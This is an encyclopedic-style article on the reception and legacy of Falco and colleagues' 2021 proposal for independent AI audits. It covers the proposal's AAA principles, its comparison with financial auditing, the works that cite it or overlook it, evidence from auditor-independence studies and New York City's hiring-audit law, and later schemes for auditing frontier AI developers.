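# Reception and legacy of Gregory Falco's 2021 proposal for independent AI audits

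## What Falco and his co-authors proposed in 2021

In July 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues published *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They proposed that outside auditors use pass-or-fail rules to check machines that act on their own decisions. Insurers, courts and government agencies would give companies reasons to submit to the audits. They called the scheme Independent Audit of AI Systems, or IAAIS (pronounced "eyes"), and based it on three "AAA" principles: an assessment of risks before a system goes into use, an audit trail of what the system does in use, and adherence to the rules of each place and industry in which it operates.

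Twenty people from a wide range of fields and organizations co-wrote the article. Gregory Falco was an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and Ben Shneiderman was a specialist in human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland. Two co-authors worked for NASA, one for the reinsurer Swiss Re and one for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Christopher Hart had chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Ryan Carrier directed ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes and promotes rules for AI audits. The rest were mostly academics in law, insurance, robotics and philosophy.

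Falco and his co-authors acknowledged a workshop series that one of them, Ashley Llorens, had helped to organise in 2019 and 2020. In the series report, *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) listed unavailable or unaffordable insurance among the consequences of poor assurance, and said that an assurance given in one context may fail in another. Both points also appear in the 2021 article.

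The article concerns systems that analyse data, reach a decision by algorithm and then act on it automatically, in uses such as healthcare, transport and financial trading. It opens with air crashes, two of them involving the Boeing 737 MAX, and crashes of Tesla cars. It covers physical, emotional and financial safety, but not harms to the environment or to social justice. Each industry would decide which of its systems needed independent audits.

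The 2021 proposal does not discuss chatbots, since it appeared sixteen months before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT had brought AI regulation into the daily news, the University of St. Gallen presented the article again in a notice titled *Governing AI safety through independent audits*. Proposals written for the newer systems set a different scope for audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The audits would cover each company as a whole, including the systems it runs only in-house. The scheme excludes firms that only deploy someone else's model, so it would usually not cover the operator of a self-driving fleet, a central case in the 2021 proposal.

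### What counts as an independent audit

Quality managers define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. ANSI's *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* takes this definition from the international standard ISO 19011. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, typically a customer checking a supplier, examines the company or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an outside body engaged for the purpose examines the company against standards that someone else has usually set in advance.

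In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) follow this convention but warn that many people do not. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, for example, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) class every contractor as a second party and keep "third party" for people with no contract, such as the ProPublica journalists who tested a score for predicting reoffending. The difference has caused trouble. When the hiring-software company pymetrics funded an audit of its product and its employees co-wrote the resulting paper, researchers objected in an open letter that the company had marketed the work as a third-party audit.

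IAAIS is a third-party audit in the conventional sense, because it is modeled on financial auditing, in which an accounting firm signs a contract with the company it examines. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) specifies that the auditor contracts with the company but acts for the public, and may not also coach the company on how to pass. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would presumably still call this a second-party audit.

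### The argument

Falco and colleagues do not number their steps. Put in order, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Statements of ethical principle do not by themselves change how people build and run automated systems.
2. Enforceable requirements could, but no single body can check every organisation.
3. Financial auditing shows that outside auditors working to common rules can create trust on that scale.
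4. A consensus process can turn laws, guidelines and best practice into rules that a system either meets or fails.
5. Insurers, courts and government agencies have enough hold over companies to make audits stick.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Falco and his co-authors establish wide agreement on ethical principles by citing a survey of 84 published sets, of which 73 mention transparency, 68 justice and fairness, and 60 the avoidance of harm. They rely on their own judgement and that of other writers for the claim that this agreement does little for the people designing systems. They assert the workload problem without measuring it, though few readers would dispute it.

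The article relies most on the example of financial auditing. Falco and his co-authors write that Generally Accepted Accounting Principles came into force in the United States in 1973, that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required listed companies to adopt them in less than 18 months, and that investors have trusted audited accounts ever since, except in cases of "malfeasance and fraud (like Enron 2001)". According to the SEC's policy statement on accounting standards (SEC, 2003), its power to prescribe accounting methods dates from statutes of the 1930s, and it had long looked to private bodies to write the standards. In December 1973 it recognised the newly founded Financial Accounting Standards Board as authoritative. The rapid change was therefore a change of standard-setter within a regime some forty years old, whose regulator could already compel compliance. AI audits would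 have to start without such a regulator, except in sectors such as aviation where an agency holds comparable powers.

Falco and his co-authors mention Enron's collapse only in that parenthesis, but ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* defends the analogy at length. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. ForHumanity treats the case as an extreme outlier among thousands of uneventful audits each year, and concludes from it that nobody should both advise a company and audit it.

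The rules would be "binary (compliant/non-compliant)", whereas the ISO definition allows an auditor to report the extent of compliance. ForHumanity argues for this strictness in *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, saying that auditors faced with a vague criterion protect themselves by presuming failure, while with a clear one both sides know what will count as proof. Much of AI ethics is hard to reduce to binary rules. In *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, Carrier (2019) proposed either splitting the grey area into yes-or-no parts or requiring the company to disclose what it does, since an auditor can check whether it has made the disclosure.

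Under ForHumanity's criteria, for example, a company must meet every "shall" criterion, but it can satisfy a "should" criterion either by doing what it recommends or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not doing so. Two systems that differ in safety can therefore pass the same criterion if both have the required documentation.

Carrier's February 2019 post already contains the name IAAIS, the binary rules and the comparison with 1973, and ForHumanity dates its first writing on the subject to 2017. The post doesn't include the AAA principles, flight recorders, or a role for insurers or courts. ForHumanity also uses "AAA", but to mean "AI, algorithmic and autonomous" systems. The earlier work makes the article's influence harder to trace, because a later writer could have taken the general idea of independent AI audits from ForHumanity.

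Insurers could enforce the proposal by refusing cover to companies that lack risk assessments and continuous logs. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), a University of Maryland summary of the article, adds that they could offer lower premiums for self-driving cars with documented safety records. Courts would enforce it through negligence suits. If a driverless car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors missed, a judge might decide that reasonable care required a "guardian driver" in the front seat. As the technology improved, the standard might shift, for example to keeping the training data up to date. Agencies could interpret statutes they already administer as requiring audits, and they can fine a company or close it down.

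### The three AAA principles

In this scheme, an assessment lists what could go wrong, whom it could affect, and what the developer or operator has done about it. Existing safety standards rank each harm by probability and severity, and the ranking helps to decide how much human oversight a function needs. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a well-understood feature is safe. More often, nobody can define all the situations the system will meet, so engineers use stress tests instead. For a system that keeps learning, the assessment also records the assumptions that someone must recheck as the model drifts.

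Falco and his colleagues wanted to base the audits on a "building code", a set of minimum specifications like those for houses. Others had proposed such codes for generic software and for medical devices, but none existed for highly automated systems. Falco and his colleagues left that task to future research, so auditors in 2021 would have lacked much of what they were meant to audit against.

The audit trail is modelled on the aircraft's flight data recorder. It logs what the system did and under what circumstances, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or a near miss. Falco and his co-authors want companies to be required to put anonymised records, including those of near misses, into a public repository. That goes further than aviation, where airlines report incidents voluntarily and the public sees only aggregate analysis that an industry safety team has approved for release.

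Two of the co-authors, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, had already studied accident investigation for robots. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out that a recorder supplies only part of the evidence, since investigators also interview witnesses and read the company's procedures. They add that aviation keeps such inquiries separate from questions of blame, so material gathered in a major investigation may not be used to support a legal claim, and similar rules within airlines encourage staff to speak openly. Under the 2021 proposal, one log would serve both to investigate accidents and to settle blame, and its readers would include insurers and courts. The proposal comes close to addressing this difficulty only once, when it suggests a no-fault scheme, similar to workers' compensation, under which firms could learn from documented mistakes "rather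 than hiding them for fear of litigation".

Falco and his co-authors also complained that there was no standard specification for a robot's black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a first draft of one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). It covered sensor readings, movements and control decisions.

Adherence means meeting the rules of every relevant jurisdiction and sector at once. A care robot in someone's home, for example, must comply with both the city's privacy law and healthcare regulation. To settle doubtful cases that an audit raises, the authors propose a national oversight board for each industry, with local committees where needed. Nevada, for example, might add its own conditions to those of a national vehicle board. They also suggest a more forceful measure, a local network that imposes the area's rules on any machine connected to it. They acknowledge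 that such a network would have to withstand attack.

### A tyre repair, followed through

The article's best example is a short one in its discussion of insurance. A self-driving car has a flat tyre, a local garage repairs it, the repair interferes with the sensors, and the car crashes. On the question of who pays, Falco and colleagues answer that the car needs a "chain of custody" in which everyone who handles it has insurance and accreditation for that kind of system. The example also extends to a whole fleet and to all three principles, though they don't take it that far.

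In its assessment before launch, the operator would list "sensors misaligned after wheel work" as a hazard, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and choose a remedy. The operator might allow only accredited garages to work on the wheels and require a calibration check before any car returns to the road. The auditor could then determine, yes or no, whether the operator has a record of that check for every repair.

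Falco had already helped to design part of such a log for cars. In *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification*, Falco and Siegel (2020) spread the record of a car's software versions and sensitive data across its small computers. A central unit reports changes to the manufacturer through a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. It does so at set intervals of time or mileage, and whenever someone plugs in a diagnostic tool or changes the configuration. These reports would reveal that a garage had loaded the wrong software. But a mechanic who knocked a sensor out of line while changing a wheel, and plugged nothing in, might leave no trace, because the design covers sensor readings only as a possible extension. The fleet would need that extension and the garage's own service record so that an insurer could divide the loss between garage, operator and manufacturer.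 If cars in other fleets had swerved after tyre repairs without hitting anything, the shared near-miss data might have revealed the pattern before anyone was hurt.

Under adherence, the national vehicle board would decide whether a calibration check is compulsory, and a local committee could ask for more. But if the assessment overlooks the tyre and no outside rule covers it, the fleet would still pass its audit, and the log would be the only evidence of what caused the crash.

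### Concessions and declared interests

Falco and his co-authors acknowledge that their framework "will require testing and refinement with active highly automated systems", a point Shneiderman repeated to UMIACS. Sector boards would multiply the number of regulators, all of which need money and staff. The co-authors present it as their opinion that many small, agile bodies would repay the cost over time better than one large one.

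They also concede that IAAIS auditors bore no legal liability for misreporting a system's safety and risked only their reputations, but say that professional licensing, with fines and disbarment, might come later. ForHumanity, by contrast, describes its own auditors as liable for the final report. Falco and his co-authors prefer incentives to mandates at first, because regulators were still learning where the risks lay. They suggest tax benefits like those for renewable energy, or conditions on public subsidies like those the United States attached to electronic health records in 2009.

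The competing-interests statement lists both lead authors as fellows of ForHumanity and Carrier as its executive director. ForHumanity describes its fellows as volunteers, so the title need not imply payment. Falco also advised the World Bank Group on regulating autonomous vehicles, and Jirotka held a fellowship to study data recorders in robots. Hart could not disclose his interests because of confidentiality agreements. According to a profile in MIT Sloan Management Review, Carrier founded ForHumanity after 25 years in finance to reduce the risks of AI through independent audits of corporate systems. The organisation had more at stake than its fellows, since Carrier said in 2019 that its income would come from donations and from companies that license its audit process and seal of approval.

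## How later work has cited and used the paper

Crossref, a registry that collects articles' reference lists from publishers, showed 180 citations of the 2021 article in June 2026, or about three a month since it appeared. This count does not distinguish passing mentions from tests of the AAA principles or rebuttals. It also leaves out most citations from preprints, though much work on AI governance circulates in that form.

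### The citing sentences

The most useful evidence comes from Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023), a review of the field that introduced a collection of articles in the journal *Digital Society*. It cites Falco's paper twice, first to support the claim that technology companies have strong incentives of their own to accept independent audits. The paper only loosely supports this claim, because Falco and his co-authors proposed ways to create such incentives and did not study whether companies already had them. The other work cited for the claim, Raji et al. (2020), is a framework for internal audits.

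Mökander then supports the point with other material, arguing that companies save money by catching faults early and can advertise a good audit result much as food makers advertise a nutrition label. Some companies have paid for audits that no law required. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check its use of AI against its published ethical principles. This is some evidence of voluntary demand, but for a milder kind of audit than the 2021 paper proposed, because AstraZeneca had chosen the principles itself.

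Later in the review, Mökander sorts research on AI audits by what it contributes: arguments that audits are needed, procedures and tools, actual audits, and studies of whether auditing works. The 2021 article falls under the arguments, with other commentaries that present independent audits as a "pragmatic approach" to governing AI. This classification overlooks the AAA principles, the industry boards and the role of insurers, which all go beyond a call for audits. It is still defensible, because an auditor could not have worked from the article alone. Mökander also finds that, as of 2023, no empirical research had backed up the claims made for AI auditing or about its limits. This finding covers the 2021 article, though Mökander does not single it out.

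The same review discusses IAAIS elsewhere, without mentioning that the article proposes a scheme of the same name. It describes a case study by Light and Panai (2022), who argue that organisations' ethical principles are gradually converging and that independent audits contribute to this. They think an auditor should support a variety of ethical approaches and not try to change anyone's values. They illustrate the argument with IAAIS, which Mökander describes as a procedure developed by ForHumanity.

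In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) list the 2021 article as one of five examples of "audits of AI systems", which they distinguish from compliance reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework, its own document on how it will keep the risks of its most capable models acceptable. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to such a review.

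A compliance review measures a company against rules it wrote itself, rather than rules written by outsiders as under IAAIS, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Homewood and colleagues recognise this and treat the adequacy of a framework as a separate question. They also avoid the word "audit" because it usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

Their paper shows how shared vocabulary can mislead anyone looking for the article's influence. It recommends an "audit trail" of what the reviewers do, such as which files they read, so that the company can guard against leaks, and it cites work on information security in support. The audit trail in the AAA principles instead records what the AI system did.

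*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a third work that lists the article, is about standard safety tests for language models. Its bibliography also includes works on risk assessment, assurance audits and AI regulation, so the article is probably there as background reading on audits.

These three works engage little with the paper directly, and none applies, tests or criticises the AAA principles. Three works out of 180 are little evidence of how the rest use the paper, but one is a review of the whole field, where a closer discussion would have fitted best.

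### Similar proposals that do not cite it

Several works on much the same subject do not cite the article. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, interpreted the European Commission's draft AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI audits under other names. Their paper came out in November, four months after the article, and does not cite it. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks and demonstrate conformity before sale, and it required the systems to log their operations automatically. Where a system was part of a product such as a medical device, the existing checks for that sector would cover the new requirements too.

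These duties correspond roughly to assessment, audit trail and adherence. But the Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021, three months before the article appeared, so it can't have taken them from the article. Mökander and colleagues also asked lawmakers to turn vague concepts into criteria that a provider can verifiably meet. Their request is close to the case for binary audit rules, but they drew it from the general literature on auditing. Much of what the article recommends was evidently in wide circulation by mid-2021.

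*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) overlaps more with the 2021 proposal, though its reference list does not include Falco's article. It calls for a permanent body to write and revise the standards that AI auditors use. One of its models is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the accounting rules on which Falco and his co-authors based their analogy. The paper also borrows from aviation and proposes expert groups for particular uses such as medicine and law enforcement, much as the 2021 article proposes a board for each industry.

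Manheim and colleagues arrive at the idea from a different worry, that fixed standards go out of date. Within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and then the ability to interpret and generate images. They argue that an audit standard written for the original version would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. They therefore prefer broad principles to detailed rules, though they expect any workable system to combine the two. Their argument counts against binary rules, but they direct it at current efforts to write AI standards in general, not at the 2021 article.

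The absence is more surprising in the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Like the 2021 article, it discusses accredited auditors, insurance and the lessons of aviation, including the Boeing 737 MAX. Its references on AI auditing include Mökander's review, the paper by Homewood and colleagues, "Outsider Oversight" and "Who Audits the Auditors?", but not the 2021 article. Brundage and his colleagues probably knew of the article, because Miles Brundage, Noemi Dreksler and Aidan Homewood had all co-written the 2025 paper that lists it. They seem to have regarded it as an example worth naming once rather than something their own proposal needed to build on.

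Later writers can also get some of the article's ideas from its authors' earlier work. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe external audits that examine system logs and documentation, consider who is liable, and may legally require interviews. For this they cite an article that Shneiderman published alone in 2020. Because writers could have drawn on that article or Carrier's 2019 post, even a close match with the 2021 proposal does not show that they used it.

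### Safety engineering and studies of discrimination

Neither "Outsider Oversight" nor "Who Audits the Auditors?" cites the article. Both are central papers from the circle around Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, and she co-wrote both, so the two omissions are not independent. The papers first appeared in June 2022, eleven months after the article, so their authors may have done most of their reading before it came out.

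A difference in background probably played a part. Mökander traces safety audits back to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain. A safety auditor uses checklists and interviews to find out whether an organisation manages its hazards, and needs the organisation's cooperation to get the evidence. Since the 1950s, social scientists have used "audit" to mean a kind of field experiment, often designed to detect discrimination. In a well-known example from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious CVs under white-sounding and black-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

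Researchers have since applied this method to software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Such tests don't need the company's permission and are often meant to expose an injustice, whereas a commercial auditor is usually paid to provide reassurance. Raji and Buolamwini later studied what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose products had performed badly, and both co-wrote "Who Audits the Auditors?".

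Falco and his co-authors worked mostly on safety and left harms to social justice out of their scope. They would have had little reason to draw on studies of discrimination, and few researchers in that field would have had reason to look for an article about flight recorders and insurance for machines.

Mökander's review offers some support for this explanation. It distinguishes audits that test a system's outputs, which are suited to detecting discrimination, from audits of a company's procedures, and reports that the two lines of research rarely engage with each other. The division is not complete, however. Homewood and colleagues cite the 2021 article and work by Raji in the same bracket. Brundage and colleagues, who are concerned with safety and security, cite both of the 2022 papers but not the 2021 article, whose concerns are closer to theirs.

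Subject matter therefore cannot be the whole reason, and the kind of publication may also matter. "Who Audits the Auditors?" reports a survey of the people and organisations that audit algorithms, which gives later authors facts to cite. The 2021 article is a commentary without new data, so a writer who already accepts that AI needs independent audits has little need to cite it.

### What the authors did next

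ForHumanity kept developing IAAIS after 2021, and its audit manual had reached version 1.5 by 2023. This mostly continued earlier work rather than reflecting the article's influence, since the scheme's name and binary rules predate the article. Adopting something the article added, such as the three AAA principles, would be a better sign of influence, but ForHumanity uses "AAA" for something else.

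The draft black-box specification that Winfield and others published in 2022 is a more specific follow-up. It supplied, at least for social robots, one of the technical pieces that the article described as missing. But given Winfield's earlier work on robot accidents, they might well have written the draft without the article.

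## Objections to the model: payment, access and pass-or-fail rules

The main objections to the 2021 proposal come from research on audits in general, not from critics of the article. The best experiment on the subject predates the article by eight years. Any reply to these objections therefore has to come from the article itself.

Raji and colleagues compared 13 existing audit schemes, from organic labels to nursing-home inspections, and sorted the differences under five design features. Scope is about who gets audited and on what question. Independence depends on who picks and pays the auditor, and privileges are the auditor's rights of access and legal protections. Professional standards govern methods and qualifications, and the last feature is what happens after the audit. Applied to the 2021 proposal, the five features give roughly these scores:

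| Design feature | What the proposal provides | What it leaves open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each industry decides which systems need audits; rules draw on existing law and practice | How complaints or incidents would direct auditors to risky systems | Good |
| Independence | Possible penalties for auditors who misreport | Who picks and pays the auditor, how long one auditor may stay, what else it may sell the client | Poor |
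| Auditor privileges | Risk assessments and continuous logs to inspect | Rights to test the system, interview staff or overcome a refusal | Fair |
| Professional standards | Common pass-or-fail rules; perhaps licensing later | Training, and checks on auditors' work | Fair |
| Action after the audit | Industry boards for doubtful cases; public incident data | Publication of audit reports; deadlines for repairs | Fair |

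### Who picks and pays the auditor

The low score for independence reflects common practice. Six of the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared use private third-party auditors, and in all six the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Such arrangements have a poor record. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

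The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year since 1996. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the rules in 2009 and 2010 for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

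Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just under it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

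The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. AI audits are harder to check, because an outsider can seldom repeat one without the developer's help, whereas the agency in Gujarat could repeat a chimney reading with standard equipment.

Falco and colleagues rely on reputation and possible licensing to keep auditors honest, with penalties that "would ideally outweigh any potential financial benefit". Gujarat's rules for plant audits already included much of this. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. Yet a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as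 little as $200, often less than taking the measurements cost. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

The Gujarat results may show only what happens when nobody enforces a licence, but enforcement requires someone to recheck the auditors' work, and the 2021 proposal doesn't provide for that. More visits from government inspectors may not be enough either. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave preliminary results from a second experiment that roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because penalties were still several steps away.

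### Two readings of Enron

Falco and colleagues treat Enron as an exception in a system that investors otherwise trust. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence of how conflicts of interest affect auditors. They point to Arthur Andersen's consulting fees, its fear of losing a lucrative client, and accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

Both descriptions can be true, since most financial audits pass without scandal. But a careless audit of an honest company also passes without scandal, so the rarity of such collapses is weak evidence that audits are good. Later events also favour the second description. In 2002 the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that auditors open to its inspections did better work than those it could not inspect, and that some of the weaker firms left the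 market. Since then, investors' trust in accounts has rested partly on the PCAOB, which the 2021 article leaves out of its comparison with finance.

The evidence for the article's own remedies is weaker. Several studies of accountants found that tightening or loosening licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. The evidence for reputation is somewhat better. In a study of stock-market research, analysts publicly recognised for accuracy were more accurate than their peers, particularly when they had a conflict of interest. But reputation can only reward good work if outsiders can tell it from bad. If only clients see an auditor's work, the auditor may benefit more from being known as lenient than as rigorous.

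Raji and colleagues would prefer that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still hope for repeat business. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question once one client supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist AI auditor could hardly stay under that limit, because so few companies build the most capable models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year on other ways of paying auditors.

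The same objection applies to newer schemes in which the state would license private bodies to compete for the business of certifying AI developers, as the Institute for Law and AI argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading auditors' independence from 0 to 3 instead of using a yes-or-no test. An outside firm paid by the company would score 2 for its independence from the company. Only an auditor that has enforceable access rights and is appointed and paid by someone else would score 3.

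### Access and company secrets

Falco and colleagues want audits to protect companies' intellectual property from "excess transparency". Auditing and secrecy can coexist, since every scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some confidential information. When the US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software, for example, companies supply their models through an interface that hides their inner workings. Raji and colleagues nonetheless consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing.

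A contract with the company may do little to improve an auditor's access. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of contracted auditors said they lacked necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 50% of auditors without a contract and none of those working in-house. The groups were small, with 16 auditors under contract and 11 without one. In one case, the hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

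The audit trail is a partial answer. Companies can prepare for an inspection. Patients at 205 English hospitals, for example, reported cleaner wards in periods when inspectors came. Staging good behaviour is harder when a log runs all the time. But on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, logs under the provider's control score only 1 out of 3 as evidence, because the provider could alter them. The lowest mark sets the overall grade, so the whole audit also scores 1, whoever pays the auditor. Falco's earlier black-box design for cars, which reports to a shared ledger, would probably score higher.

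The 2021 proposal would make anonymised incident data public and calls for companies to be open about known risks, but it does not specify whether outsiders would see the audit report. Auditors currently disclose little. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, told them that clients would not hire her if she insisted on disclosure. About 82% of the survey's respondents wanted the law to require disclosure, though they split almost evenly between disclosing full methods and results and disclosing a summary of key figures.

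Companies can also ignore an audit more easily when it is secret. Four in five auditors in the survey had recommended changes that the company never made. Publishing results does not reliably solve this. In food safety, one study found that businesses complied better once inspectors' results became public, while others found no benefit. Raji and colleagues suggest a register of audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to approved applicants. Outsiders could use such a register with the incident repository in the 2021 proposal to check which auditors had passed systems that later failed. Anonymous incident records would prevent that comparison unless a regulator could identify the systems involved.

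### Clear rules and box-ticking

Evidence from accounting gives some support to binary audit rules. Raji and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which moving towards rule-based procedures reduced auditing errors and made auditors more independent. Vague rules also produce inconsistent verdicts. In another study they cite, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review improved their consistency, so stricter rules are not the only remedy.

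The same review warns that very detailed standards can turn auditors into box-tickers who stop exercising judgement and handle unusual cases badly. A related problem arose in Gujarat, where auditors knew from the fixed limit what number to invent, and the false readings clustered just below it. The regulator therefore learned little about which plants were clean, even though the rule was clear.

Of the practitioners surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 47% wanted the law to define what an audit involves and 53% wanted it to set only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, head of the auditing company Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract disingenuous firms, while O'Neil feared that a definition would be too narrow. Writing about European and British laws on online platforms, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic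 Audits* that traditional audit firms may turn ambitious methods into standard routines, or dilute them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. The 2021 proposal is exposed to this risk because it models AI audits on financial auditing.

Falco and colleagues do not discuss box-ticking. Their scheme does leave room for judgement in the risk assessment, which calls for stress tests and for the views of people the system affects. The rules would determine how far an auditor could question a poor assessment. An auditor could easily apply a rule that requires only a stress test, but a company could satisfy it with a weak test. Requiring the test to be severe enough would bring back the judgement that binary rules are meant to remove.

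### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that audits can go wrong even when they are compulsory and their results are public. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. Raji and colleagues complained that Falco's proposal did not specify how auditors would be selected or vetted. The city's final rules bar people from serving as auditors if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rules still allow the company to choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

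The audit compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish poor figures and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. In that respect the law is weaker than the 2021 proposal, under which a system could fail its audit.

Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it.

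In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a critical review of the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied on complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the reviewers' test calls about hiring tools.

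The law's record bears on the 2021 article's premise that public authorities can enforce audits. It does not test the AAA principles, because the law concerns discrimination, which the article leaves aside. Most of the law's problems arose before an auditor's independence could matter, because employers decided whether they needed an audit and the city seldom checked. The industry boards that Falco and colleagues propose would name the systems requiring audits, which could remove much of the employers' discretion. The boards would still need staff to find companies that did not come forward.

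### Sector rules and general-purpose models

Dividing the work by industry is one of the proposal's more popular features. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 73% of respondents preferred several specialist regulators to one central body. The arrangement suits a braking system or an insulin pump, but it works less well when a hospital, a bank and a school all build on the same language model. Each industry's board would see only its own application, while some of the risk lies with the model's developer.

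Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an audit can assess one system correctly but still misjudge the company. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs in-house. A new tool or a looser filter may change a system's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its product well but guard its model weights poorly, and these are the files a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. An industry board would not be well placed to notice most of these problems.

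They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper levels were forecasts that assumed heavy investment.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as seen in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
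| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, some private information | Glaring faults, while largely trusting the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to model internals | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
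| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

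These levels are compatible with binary rules because they grade the auditor's confidence, not the system. An auditor could apply the same yes-or-no criterion at any level, but a pass at AAL-1 may mean only that a few weeks of testing found no dangerous behaviour, while a pass at AAL-3 would rest on years of access. The 2021 proposal has only one kind of pass, so an insurer could not tell from the result how thoroughly the auditor had examined the system.

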